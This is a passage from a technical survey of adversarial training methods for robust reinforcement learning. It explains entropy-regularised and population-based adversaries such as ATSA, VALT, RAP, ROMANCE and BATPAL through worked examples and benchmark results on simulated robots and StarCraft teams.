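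A deterministic adversary that keeps learning would eventually switch to the attack that does 9 damage, so the agent would meet both attacks in turn, but the agent could lose its defence against one while practising against the other. An adversary with an entropy bonus keeps using both attacks and changes their proportions gradually. If the agent cuts the damage of the stronger attack from 10 to 8.9, a deterministic adversary abandons that attack at once, while an adversary with an entropy bonus and a temperature of 1 still uses it 47% of the time.

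Raising the temperature to 5 weakens the adversary further. It now does 1.20 units less damage than it could, and a tenth of the agent's practice is against an attack that barely hurts it.

The bonus also corrects a weakness of the equilibrium adversary in the swap game. An adversary that reverses half of the reports, whatever the agent does, gives the agent no reason to change its policy. With an entropy bonus, the adversary's choice depends on the agent. When the agent follows a fraction $t$ of the reports, swapping does $2t-1$ more damage than reporting honestly, so the adversary swaps with probability

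$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2t-1)/\tau}}$$

At $\tau=0.5$, an agent that follows 80% of reports faces an adversary that swaps 77% of them, so it gains by following fewer. If the agent follows 55%, the adversary swaps 55%, and the agent's incentive to follow fewer is about a fifth as strong. As long as the adversary keeps up with the agent, it always pushes the agent towards $t=\tfrac12$, the policy with the best worst case, and the push weakens as the agent approaches it. At a temperature of zero, the adversary pushes at full strength until the agent passes one half, then pushes equally hard in the opposite direction.

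### Why the bonus belongs with the director

The entropy bonus weakens an adversary more when the adversary has more things to randomise. With $n$ possible perturbations, the adversary gives up at most $\tau\log n$ units of damage, which is a small amount for three perturbations but can be large for images. Suppose an adversary can shift each of an Atari agent's 28,224 pixel values up or down, and the effects add up. Shifting every pixel in the harmful direction does 100 units of damage, and shifting every pixel the other way helps the agent by 100. At a temperature of 1, the best adversary moves each pixel in the harmful direction with a probability of only 0.502, and its expected damage is 0.35. It is almost pure noise, because the bonus for 28,224 random choices outweighs the damage. The temperature would have to be about 0.006 for the expected damage to reach 50.

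A director avoids this because it chooses among a few policy changes instead of thousands of pixel values. If the agent has three actions and the director picks one of them as a target, the bonus has the modest drawback shown in the table. PA-AD already had such a director but did not substantially reward it for entropy.

Guo and colleagues' StarCraft version of PA-AD can train the director with either QMIX or MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO. A director trained with QMIX is deterministic apart from its exploration. QMIX learns a value for each unit's actions and combines these into a team value that never falls when one unit's value rises. The team value is therefore highest when each unit takes its own highest-valued action.

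Chen, Huang and Schneider (2024) point out in *Soft-QMIX* that this way of assigning credit conflicts with maximum-entropy learning, which rewards a policy for both return and entropy. QMIX only has to rank each unit's actions correctly, but a maximum-entropy policy weights actions exponentially by value, so the gaps between their values also matter. Suppose a unit's two actions have values of 1 and 0, while the team's value differs by 8 between them. At a temperature of 1, the unit would choose the better action 73% of the time instead of the correct 99.97%.

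Units that draw their actions separately also cannot reproduce every joint distribution. Suppose a director assigns each of two units to target A or B. Sending both to A does 10 points of damage, sending one to each does 9, and sending both to B does 2. At a temperature of 1, the ideal director sends both units to B in about 0.02% of cases, but it sends each unit to B 21% of the time. If the director draws each unit's target separately with those odds, it sends both to B in 4.5% of cases. The problem disappears only if each unit's target adds a fixed amount of damage, whatever the other unit's target is. A director rewarded for entropy therefore needs to divide the team's value between its units in a way that suits stochastic policies.

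### ATSA

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) build such a director in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*. Their method, Adversarial Training with Stochastic Adversary (ATSA), trains the adversary online alongside a team of agents. Three of its four designers also worked on the StarCraft versions of ATLA and PA-AD.

ATSA addresses two faults that Zhou and colleagues find in earlier methods. One is overfitting, in which a team learns to withstand the perturbations used in training but remains vulnerable to others. Lee and colleagues saw this in StarCraft teams trained against gradient-based false observations. The other is that earlier adversaries do not use prior information about the attacked agents' policy. This criticism applies more to ATLA than to PA-AD, whose generator already uses the gradients of the agent's network.

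ATSA's adversary has two parts. The *stochastic director* (SDor) perturbs the agents' policies. It learns to minimise the team's expected reward while maximising the entropy of its own policy. This is the same objective as above, but applied to changes in policy instead of observations. Zhou and colleagues expect the entropy term to produce diverse adversarial behaviour. The *SDor-guided generator* (STor) uses the director's guidance to create the false observations.

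A further component, the SDor-STor loss, measures the difference between the policy change that the director advises and the change that the false observations cause. The two-reading agent from the discussion of generators shows why this difference matters when a director is rewarded for entropy. Requests for a probability of 0.5, 0.4 or 0.1 all led to the same false reading and a probability of 0.525, so the gaps are 0.025, 0.125 and 0.425. A director that chooses among these requests with equal probability has an entropy of 1.58 bits, but the agent always receives the same false reading.

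An entropy bonus makes this worse, because requests with the same effect do equal damage and so get equal probability. Suppose one request leads to an observation that does 10 units of damage, and three others lead to a second observation that does 9. At a temperature of 1, the agent sees the less damaging observation 52% of the time, compared with 27% if only one request led to it. A generator trained to reduce the gap will make different requests produce different observations as far as it can, but it cannot cause a change of policy that the perturbation set rules out.

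Zhou and colleagues prove that the director's policy converges to a global optimum within *factorised maximum-entropy* multi-agent learning, a framework that splits the team's value between its members while rewarding entropy. They also prove that this director leads to the optimal adversary. At a positive temperature, the optimum is the best trade-off between damage and entropy, so it need not be the most damaging adversary. Against a fixed team, a deterministic adversary can always achieve the maximum damage.

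Convergence proofs for maximum-entropy learning normally assume exact value estimates and an environment that does not change. In ATSA, the director's environment includes the team, which is learning at the same time. A proof that the director converges against a fixed team therefore wouldn't imply that both converge when they learn together.

Zhou and colleagues tested ATSA on StarCraft II tasks and in autonomous driving scenarios. They report that it made teams robust to diverse perturbations of their observations, maintained outstanding performance without perturbations, and outperformed state-of-the-art methods. These results support the design as a whole, but ATSA combines an entropy bonus, a new generator and a new loss, so a lead over ATLA or PA-AD could come from any of them.

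### An adversary that starts from expected noise

For single agents, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, reach nearly the same formula from a different starting point. They begin with a *prior* $p(\hat s\mid s)$, the distribution of errors that an engineer expects from the sensor anyway, and penalise the adversary for departing from it:

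$$\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\nu,\ a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]+\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\nu(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The solution weights the prior by the same kind of exponential:

$$\nu(\hat s\mid s)\propto p(\hat s\mid s)\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\,Q(s,a)\Big)$$

If the prior is uniform over the perturbation set, the KL divergence is a constant minus the adversary's entropy, so this adversary is the same as one with an entropy bonus. Other priors allow more realistic noise. Suppose a car's GPS error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and each metre of error to the right lowers the car's return by 1 unit. The adversary's distribution is then a bell curve of the same width, centred $4/\tau$ metres to the right. At a temperature of 4 the average error is 1 metre, and at a temperature of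 1 it is 4 metres. The error has no hard limit like $\epsilon$, but large errors are rare.

For a robot, nobody can compute this distribution exactly, so Nakanishi and colleagues approximate it by sampling. At each step, their "soft worst attack" does the following:

1. It draws $N$ false observations from the prior. They used $N=64$.
2. It runs the agent's policy on each one to get an action.
3. It asks the critic for the value of each action in the true state.
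4. It picks one of the $N$ observations with probability proportional to $e^{-Q/\tau}$.

This needs no gradients, and a computer can process all 64 samples at once. The approximation is poor when damaging observations are rare under the prior. Nakanishi and colleagues say the method may miss the worst cases when the observation is an image, and that it doesn't suit situations where deliberate cyberattacks are expected.

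The agent learns with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that rewards the agent for its own entropy, with a separate temperature $\tau_\pi$. The value of showing $\hat s$ in state $s$ is

$$V(s,\hat s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[Q(s,a)-\tau_\pi\log\pi(a\mid\hat s)\big]$$

During training, the adversary uses $V$ in place of the plain average of $Q$. The critic learns to predict the target

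$$r-\gamma\,\tau\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim p}\Big[e^{-V(s',\hat s')/\tau}\Big]$$

averaged over next states $s'$. The logarithm makes this a soft minimum over the possible perturbations. For example, if three equally likely perturbations would leave the agent with 0, 1 and 8, their average is 3, but the soft minimum is 0.79 at a temperature of 1 and 1.98 at a temperature of 5. The critic therefore expects later attacks but does not assume the worst at every step.

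The policy then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[\tau_\pi\log\pi(a\mid\hat s)-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here the agent acts on the false observation, while the critic rates the action in the true state. The adversary stays fixed during this update. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that repeated critic updates converge for a fixed policy, and that the ideal policy update never lowers the agent's value against a fixed adversary. They acknowledge they cannot prove the final policy optimal, because the adversary changes whenever the agent does.

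They also derive a simpler adversary, the "epsilon worst attack", which shows the worst observation it can find with probability $\kappa$ and otherwise draws uniformly from the perturbation set. For three attacks with damages of 10, 9 and 2, $\kappa=0.6$ gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13. The expected damage is 8.80, the same as with exponential weights at a temperature of 5, but the entropy is lower, at 1.10 bits instead of 1.36. This adversary uses the attack that does 9 no more often than the one that does 2, but it needs only the single worst observation, which it looks for by gradient descent on the critic's estimate.

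### Results with the soft constrained adversary

Nakanishi and colleagues tested both adversaries on the four robots from ATLA's experiments. For the soft worst attack, the prior was Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.30 on Hopper and 0.15 on the others, and the training temperature was 4. They attacked the trained agents at temperatures from 2048, where the attack is almost plain noise, down to 0, where it always picks the worst of the 64 samples. Ordinary SAC agents lost much of their return as the attacks got stronger. Agents trained with the adversary did at least as well as agents trained with a smoothness penalty like SA-PPO's at attack temperatures of 4 or more. On Hopper, the adversary-trained agents did worse than the penalty agents at attack temperatures of 1 and below, where the attacker was stronger than the adversary they had trained with.

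Agents trained with the epsilon worst attack faced bounded perturbations, including those from ATLA's adversary and PA-AD. Under the stronger attacks, they matched or beat the penalty agents on HalfCheetah and Ant, and were slightly worse on Walker2d, where the perturbation budget is smallest. When Nakanishi and colleagues removed the adversary from the critic's updates, the agents became less robust and their results varied more between runs. Removing it from the policy's updates lowered performance. The agent therefore needs both a critic that accounts for attacks and a policy trained on false observations.

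### Taking the adversary from the agent's own critic

ATLA's adversary needs its own experience because it learns from what the current agent does, and the agent keeps changing. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, the same group's 2025 paper, explains why these additional steps are unnecessary when the agent has an action-value critic. For a fixed policy, the adversary's value for showing $\hat s$ in state $s$ is the agent's value with the sign reversed:

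$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,\hat s)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

Suppose the critic values accelerating at 10 and braking at 4 in the car's true state. If the true position makes the car accelerate 90% of the time, the expected value is 9.4. If a false position makes it accelerate half the time, the expected value is 7. The false position therefore lowers the expected value by 2.4. Calculating this damage takes one pass through the policy and the critic, with no driving. The state can come from stored experience because the calculation uses the current policy. As in the 2024 method, the critic has to learn its values under attack, so that 10 and 4 already account for later false readings.

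The 2025 paper calls this method *virtual alternative training*, or VALT. One version, VALT-EPS, uses the epsilon worst attack. The other, VALT-SOFT, replaces the 64 samples with a network that learns to produce the exponential distribution. With a uniform prior, this network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\nu}\big[\tau\log\nu(\hat s\mid s)+V(s,\hat s)\big]$$

inside the perturbation set. The second term draws it towards observations that leave the agent with little, and the first keeps it spread out. The adversary is therefore still a learner, but it learns from the critic instead of from its own trials.

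The choice of training data still matters. On HalfCheetah, the agent collected all its experience under false observations, but doing the same on Ant made VALT-SOFT so pessimistic that training failed. The paper recommends using false observations for about half of the experience. The stored data also come from earlier policies and adversaries rather than the current ones, and the paper leaves this mismatch for future work.

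The table gives the clean return, the lowest average return under any attack, and the number of environment steps in millions. The ATLA agents use PPO, with a smoothness penalty on every task except Walker2d. In the row "SAC agent, PPO adversary", the agent and adversary take turns training, as in ATLA.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 5082 / 3504 (10) | 3484 / 1806 (10) | 3948 / 2359 (10) | 5433 / 2408 (20) |
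| SAC | 10985 / −51 (1) | 3199 / 2979 (0.5) | 5866 / 337 (1.5) | 6583 / −1953 (3) |
| SAC with penalty | 6350 / 2026 (1) | 3237 / 2947 (0.5) | 5840 / 5180 (1.5) | 6790 / 68 (3) |
| SAC agent, PPO adversary | 7487 / 1823 (6) | 3359 / 3198 (5.5) | 3493 / 1343 (6.5) | 6351 / −354 (13) |
| VALT-EPS | 6027 / 4647 (1) | 3297 / 3212 (0.5) | 5901 / 3442 (1.5) | 6332 / 1487 (3) |
| VALT-SOFT | 5881 / 3584 (1) | 3228 / 2986 (0.5) | 5604 / 4981 (1.5) | 6719 / 2757 (3) |

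VALT trained on the same number of steps as ordinary SAC, and between about a seventh and a twentieth as many as ATLA. VALT-SOFT's worst result was also higher than ATLA's on all four robots, though only by 80 points on HalfCheetah. Alternating a SAC agent with a PPO adversary took another 5 million steps, or 10 million on Ant, and did worse than both versions of VALT on every robot except Hopper.

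The gain in robustness over simpler methods depends on the robot. On Hopper, ordinary SAC agents kept over 90% of their return under every attack, so there was little to improve. On Walker2d, the penalty alone did better than either version of VALT. On HalfCheetah and Ant, VALT did much better than the penalty alone, but the VALT agents there also used the penalty, so their results come from the combination. On Ant, PPO agents trained with the penalty for 10 million steps scored 3196 under the worst attack, which was higher than VALT-SOFT's worst score. That comparison is slightly unfair to VALT-SOFT because its worst score came from an attack on the action-value critic, which PPO agents do not have. Its lowest score under the other attacks was 3088, still below the PPO agents' 3196.

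The paper suggests that VALT beats ordinary alternating training because it aims for a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player favours better choices without always taking the best one. Alternating training aims for a Nash equilibrium, which can be much harder to reach. The results do not confirm this explanation, because VALT's adversary also needs no separate trials to keep up with the agent, which could account for the advantage.

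### Separating entropy from strength

None of these comparisons shows whether the randomness itself helped. Nakanishi and colleagues came closest when they raised the training temperature from 4 to 2048 on HalfCheetah. The agents trained at 2048 had a higher clean return but were less robust against attacks at temperatures of 24 and below. Cutting the number of samples from 64 to 1, which turns the adversary into plain Gaussian noise, had the same effect.

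This test varies only the temperature, but raising the temperature makes the adversary weaker as well as more random, so the loss of robustness could come entirely from the loss of strength. The temperatures are also near the two extremes. A HalfCheetah agent that earns 6 points per step has a value of about 600 with a discount factor of 0.99. If two false observations differ in value by 12 points, 2% of that value, an adversary at a temperature of 4 picks the worse one 20 times as often, assuming that the code does not rescale rewards. At 2048 it picks them almost equally often. The test is therefore closer to comparing a nearly greedy adversary with random noise, and it gives little evidence about the range in between, where an adversary would regularly use several strong attacks.

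The epsilon worst attack provides some evidence about deterministic adversaries. Nakanishi and colleagues raised $\kappa$ from 0 to either 0.8 or 1 during training and kept whichever final value worked better on each robot. At $\kappa=1$ the adversary always shows the worst observation it can find. They report that both settings worked well, which suggests that randomness at the end of training was not essential. VALT-EPS was more robust on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and VALT-SOFT on Walker2d and Ant, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness because the two versions search for damaging observations in different ways.

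Standard baselines for StarCraft teams have the same limitation. Lee and colleagues train some teams under random interference, either Gaussian noise on one randomly chosen unit's observation or, with 30% probability at each step, a random legal action for one unit. They train other teams against ATLA's adversary. Random interference resembles an adversary at infinite temperature, and ATLA's adversary resembles one at a temperature near zero, but the two also differ in strength, and only ATLA's adversary learns.

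A direct test would hold expected damage constant and vary only the entropy. If three attacks do 10, 9 and 2 units of damage, an adversary at a temperature of about 4 does 9 units on average, the same as an adversary that always uses the second attack. If agents trained against the stochastic adversary were more robust to new attacks, the variety of attacks would be the likely reason. Because the damages change as the agent learns, an experimenter would have to adjust the temperature or the perturbation budget throughout training to keep the two adversaries equally strong.

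## Mixed strategies and populations of adversaries

An entropy bonus makes an adversary randomise its actions at every step. The alternative is to draw an adversary at random at the start of each episode and keep it until the episode ends. This is a mixed strategy over policies, each of which may be deterministic.

### One draw per step or one per episode

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, explain the difference between randomizing at every step and randomizing once with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. Suppose the wind moves the robot 1 cm sideways at each of 100 steps. If the adversary tosses a coin at every step, the pushes mostly cancel and the robot typically ends about 10 cm off course. If it tosses one coin at the start and keeps that wind direction throughout,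 the robot ends 100 cm off course. Both adversaries push north on half of all steps on average, but only the second gives the robot an incentive to learn to handle a steady wind.

An adversary with memory could produce the steady wind on its own by choosing a direction with a coin toss at the first step and keeping it. A memoryless adversary can do this only if it can tell from the state which way it pushed before.

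Drawing the adversary once per episode also lets an agent with memory learn which adversary it faces. In the steering problem, the wheel's angle is $0.75a+0.25b$ and the loss is its square, where $a$ is the car's action and $b$ is a push of 1 to the right or −1 to the left. Suppose one adversary pushes right on 80% of steps, another on 20%, and a coin toss picks one of them before each episode. A car without memory does best by steering straight, with an expected loss of 0.0625 per step, the same as if a coin toss decided every push.

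A car with memory can count the pushes. Each push to the right multiplies by four the odds that the car faces the first adversary, so after three more pushes to the right than to the left, the odds are 64 to 1. The car can then steer slightly left, at $a=-0.2$, and cut the loss to 0.04. But if the second adversary takes over mid-episode, the same steering gives a loss of 0.13 per step until the car revises its estimate.

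### Training against a population

Vinitsky and colleagues call their method RAP, for "robustness via adversary populations". It starts with $n$ adversaries whose networks have different random weights. For each episode, RAP picks one adversary uniformly at random and adds its action to the agent's. The adversary's action is limited to a quarter of the agent's maximum. PPO then updates the agent on all the episodes and each adversary on the episodes it played.

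This objective does not reward the adversaries for being different. The game is still zero-sum, so if the agent has a single worst weakness, all the adversaries should converge on it. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting weights and gradient noise to keep the adversaries different. They also expect that an agent that learns to cancel one adversary will expose a new weakness to another.

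To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues trained agents from different random seeds, each with its own adversary or adversaries, and then swapped the adversaries. Agents trained against one adversary scored well against it and far worse against one from any other seed. Agents trained against three were generally robust to the swap. However, the two kinds of agent faced different opponents, and the researchers acknowledge that the adversaries from the populations may have been weaker. They therefore base their argument on tests with changed physics.

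Each cell in the table gives the average return over tests that varied the robot's mass and overall friction, followed by the average over eight tests that varied the friction of separate body parts. The training settings were chosen using the first set of tests, so the second is the fairer measure. *Domain randomisation* trains without an adversary, varying mass and friction at random over the same ranges as the first set of tests.

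| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1182 / 472 | 5659 / 5592 | 6336 / 2908 |
| One adversary | 1094 / 913 | 5593 / 5664 | 6349 / 3206 |
| Three adversaries | 2039 / 1598 | 5912 / 6046 | 6432 / 3272 |
| Five adversaries | 2021 / 1565 | 6323 / 6406 | 6438 / 3203 |
| Domain randomisation | 2662 / 1636 | 3864 / 3656 | 6743 / 3613 |

The population of adversaries made a large difference on Hopper, a modest one on HalfCheetah and almost none on Ant. Even on Hopper, the average is misleading. In five of the eight body-part tests, agents trained against three adversaries scored between 2,080 and 2,240 and beat domain randomisation. In the other three they scored about 600, barely more than ordinary agents, while domain randomisation scored about 1,700. Adversaries that can only add to the agent's actions cannot reproduce the effect of every change in friction.

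Domain randomisation did badly on HalfCheetah because its agents learned to do well at low friction at the expense of return at other friction levels. With a friction range of 0.5 to 1.5 instead of 0.1 to 0.9, it was the most robust method on that robot as well. RAP did not depend on choosing a good range.

Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to eleven adversaries on Hopper. Robustness increased up to three adversaries and then roughly declined. They suspect that larger populations leave each adversary undertrained, since the total experience stayed the same, but they did not test this. They also don't claim to know why populations help. The population may approximate a mixed equilibrium, or training several adversaries may simply make it more likely that one turns out strong. They suggest giving a single adversary a random input, so that one network can play many strategies, and checking whether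 the population's advantage disappears.

### Evolving attackers for a team

*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROMANCE, a method that rewards attackers for being different from one another. It trains StarCraft teams against attackers that can override a unit's action at most $K$ times per episode. The attacker learns only when to attack and which unit to target. A fixed rule then makes the victim take the action with the lowest value according to its own value network. PA-AD splits the task similarly between its director and generator.

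An attacker allowed only a few strikes may waste them all at the start. Yuan and colleagues discourage this by penalising departures from a reference distribution that nearly always chooses "no attack". The resulting policy weights each action's reference probability by an exponential of the action's value, as the soft constrained adversary does with its prior, so each attacker also randomises at every step.

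The measure of variety is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. For $n$ attackers with victim-selection policies $v_1,\dots,v_n$ and average policy $\bar v$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(v_j\,\|\,\bar v)$$

Suppose two attackers can each hit a medic or a marine. If one always hits the medic and the other always hits the marine, the divergence between their policies is 1 bit. If both decide by a coin toss, the divergence is zero, although each policy has an entropy of 1 bit. An entropy bonus would therefore favour the coin-tossers, whereas ROMANCE's bonus favours the specialists. ROMANCE computes the divergence only in states where at least one attacker strikes, because the attackers do nothing at most other times.

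The current attackers could still drift away from earlier tactics, and the team could then forget how to resist them. ROMANCE therefore keeps an archive of past attackers and repeats this cycle:

1. Select a population from the archive, favouring the attackers that do the most damage.
2. Train these attackers on damage and divergence together.
3. Compare each new attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If they differ by more than a threshold, add the new one. Otherwise keep one of the two at random.
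4. Delete the oldest attacker when the archive is full.

The team trains with QMIX, alternating with the attackers. The table gives the average of the win rates on six StarCraft maps. The RARL and RAP teams use versions of those methods adapted to StarCraft.

| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 95% | 75% | 32% |
| Random attacks | 96% | 76% | 53% |
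| RARL | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| RAP | 94% | 80% | 70% |
| ROMANCE | 96% | 83% | 83% |

ROMANCE's own procedure produced the evolved attackers, which gives its teams an advantage in the last column. ROMANCE beat RAP by a statistically significant margin on four of six maps against those attackers, but on only one against random attacks. The evidence for rewarding variety is therefore weaker than it appears from the last column, though ROMANCE's teams lost no performance on average when there was no attack.

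Their robustness also extended to more frequent attacks. On a map with five units per side, teams trained with eight strikes per episode won 42% of games against fourteen strikes, compared with 19% for RARL and 14% for RAP. Yuan and colleagues also report that when an attacker drew a heavily armoured unit away from the group, an ordinary team charged without it and took severe losses, while the ROMANCE team retreated and waited for the unit to return.

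ROMANCE remains a common baseline. Lee and colleagues used its official code in the 2026 comparison that favoured IBAL. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same code for its team versions of RARL and RAP, so those results do not come from independent implementations.

### Sampling policies with noisy gradients

A population approximates a mixed strategy with a handful of networks. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, start from the full problem, in which each player chooses a probability distribution over all possible network weights:

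$$\max_{p}\ \min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p,\ \omega\sim q}\big[J(\theta,\omega)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the agent's weights, $\omega$ for the adversary's, and $J$ for the agent's return. This expectation is linear in each distribution, even when $J$ is a complicated function of the weights. However, no computer can store a general distribution over thousands of weights.

Their method, MixedNE-LD, samples from the distributions instead. It uses *Langevin dynamics*, which adds random noise $\xi$ to every gradient step:

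$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\omega)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\sigma\,\xi$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The adversary takes noisy steps in the opposite direction to the agent's. If the adversary stayed fixed and the steps were small, the agent's weights would keep moving, and over time they would visit each setting with a frequency proportional to $e^{J/\sigma^2}$. An entropy bonus gives the same exponential at temperature $\sigma^2$, but here it applies to whole policies.

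A simple game illustrates the effect of noise. The agent picks a number $\theta$, the adversary picks a number $\omega$, and the agent's return is $\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega$. The equilibrium is at $\theta=\omega=0$. But ordinary training stops if it reaches $\theta=0.5$ and $\omega=1$, because both gradients are zero there. The agent's return at that point is −0.25, the lowest that any $\theta$ gives against $\omega=1$. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that idealised gradient training always ends at such a point if $\theta\omega$ starts above 0.5, and that noisy steps move away from it on average. They say these examples concern the stability of training, not whether a mixed equilibrium is a better goal.

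In practice, MixedNE-LD does not train the agent against a varied set of adversaries. In a round, each player takes up to 15 noisy steps against the other's frozen weights, then moves its own weights towards a running average of those it has visited. The method outputs one agent and one adversary. Under the published schedule, the noise also falls below 1% of its starting strength after 100,000 updates, when each player still takes only two steps per round.

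Kamalaruban and colleagues tested MixedNE-LD on eight simulated robots, using the blended-action model of Tessler and colleagues, in which the adversary contributes a tenth of each action. They compared it with the gradient training that Tessler and colleagues had used and with Extra-Adam, an optimiser that computes each update using gradients from one step ahead. They did not compare it with RARL, because RARL's adversary pushes on chosen parts of the body, which blended actions cannot represent. They report that after half a million steps, agents trained with MixedNE-LD were more robust to changes in mass and friction than agents trained with either baseline, including on a pendulum task where the earlier gradient training had failed.

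In another experiment, they removed the adversary and trained an ordinary agent with noisy gradient steps, one per round. Its robustness was comparable to or better than that of agents trained against an adversary without the noise. Much of the benefit may therefore come from noise in the agent's own weights. The search over settings also favoured MixedNE-LD, because it covered 24 combinations for each robot, compared with six for each baseline.

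### When the attacker's aim is unknown

*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) drops the assumption that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. An attacker may have some other goal, and a faulty robot has none, so a team prepared only for the worst case may respond badly to both. In the paper's model, an attacker may take over one team member, and chance determines the attacker's *type*, or aim, at the start of the episode. The other members don't know which teammate is compromised or what the attacker is trying to do. Game theorists call this a *Bayesian game*, because each player holds beliefs about the others' types and updates them from what it sees.

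There are infinitely many possible aims, so Kazari and Dán group attackers by the damage they do to a reference team trained without any attacker:

$$\text{severity}=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}$$

$V$ is the reference team's return under this attacker, $V_{\max}$ is its return with no attacker, and $V_{\min}$ is its return under the worst attacker. If these are 14, 20 and 4, the severity is 0.375. The method, BATPAL, divides the severity scale into four equal bands and trains one attacker network for each. Each network learns to damage the current team as much as possible while keeping its damage to the reference team within its band.

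Kazari and Dán prove that two attackers with different severities must behave differently, but the guarantee is weak. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, a difference of 20 in the reference team's return guarantees a KL divergence of only 0.03 bits. Severity also doesn't capture how an attacker does damage. An attacker that abandons its teammates and one that blocks their path could fall into the same severity band, and BATPAL would then train against only the one that does more damage to the current team.

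The defenders use memory explicitly, through a recurrent network that reads each agent's history and estimates the probability of every combination of victim and band. The agent's policy receives this estimate along with its observations. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, from 2024, had already given agents beliefs about which teammate was compromised, but assumed that the attacker was always worst-case. The table lists that method as EIR-MAPPO and gives win rates on two StarCraft maps, first with a team of five units and then with ten. None of the methods was trained against these three attackers. The last column shows a team that was trained against the attacker in question and told that it was present.

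| Attacker | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | RAP | Ordinary MAPPO | Attacker known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 / 100% | 96 / 98% | 94 / 100% | 96 / 100% | 100 / 100% |
| Maximises damage | 72 / 89% | 35 / 75% | 20 / 78% | 0 / 46% | 75 / 87% |
| Trades some damage for stealth | 52 / 82% | 27 / 62% | 21 / 78% | 10 / 47% | 83 / 90% |
| Puts more weight on stealth | 71 / 92% | 56 / 80% | 74 / 83% | 38 / 42% | 90 / 96% |

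BATPAL had the highest win rate of the four methods against all but one of these attacks. When the attack was most damaging, its win rate was close to that of the team that knew its attacker, but it was well below that team's on the smaller map when the attacker was stealthier.

In further tests on the smaller map, removing the beliefs cut BATPAL's win rate against the damage-maximising attacker from 72% to 33%. Giving the policy the attacker's true band and victim instead of an estimate was hardly better, at 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that the band describes how severe an attack is, not what the attacker does, so even a correct label can mislead the team about an unfamiliar attack. A team trained against four attackers that had stopped learning, each with a different balance between damage and stealth, won 42%. That variety did not prepare it well for the first of the stealthy attackers,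 against which it won only 14%, although its training partners were of the same general kind.

### Kinds of variety and their cost

| Method | What makes the adversaries differ | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | Random starting weights | Less experience for each adversary |
| ROMANCE | A reward for striking different units at different times | Training a population and maintaining an archive |
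| MixedNE-LD | Noise in the weight updates | Up to 15 inner updates per round |
| BATPAL | Separate bands of severity | A reference team, four attackers and a belief network |

RAP is the simplest to add to an existing training loop. Vinitsky and colleagues processed all the adversaries in one batch, so a population took no longer to train than a single adversary, although their machines ran out of memory with more than eleven. However, RAP uses a lot of experience. Their settings amount to 70 million steps for every agent, which leaves about 14 million for each of five adversaries, while ATLA's agents trained for only 5 to 10 million. BATPAL needs extra computation because its attackers must play against both the current team and the reference team. Kazari and Dán limit this by updating only one of the four attackers per team update.

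The experiments with all four methods used adversaries that alter or replace actions. A population of ATLA's observation adversaries would be harder to train, because each would have a larger problem to learn and only a fraction of the experience to learn from. PA-AD would make a population more practical because it splits the adversary into a director and a generator, and several directors could share one generator.

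## Why joint training becomes unstable, and what steadies it

Joint training can fail in at least four ways. The agent and the adversary can keep cycling through strategies without converging. The adversary can become so strong that the agent gets no useful signal. Value estimates can become outdated as the opponent changes. In cooperative tasks, an adversary that plays as a teammate can earn its reward by refusing to do the task. These failures have separate causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others and can make them worse.

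### How the players circle each other

The swap game shows the circling in its simplest form. When the agent follows a fraction $t$ of the reports and the adversary swaps a fraction $q$, the expected return is $t(1-q)+(1-t)q$, with the equilibrium at one half for both. Suppose both players learn by gradient steps of size $h$, taken at the same moment. The agent changes $t$ by $h(1-2q)$ and the adversary changes $q$ by $-h(1-2t)$. With $x=t-\tfrac12$ and $y=q-\tfrac12$, one step gives

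$$x'=x-2hy,\qquad y'=y+2hx$$

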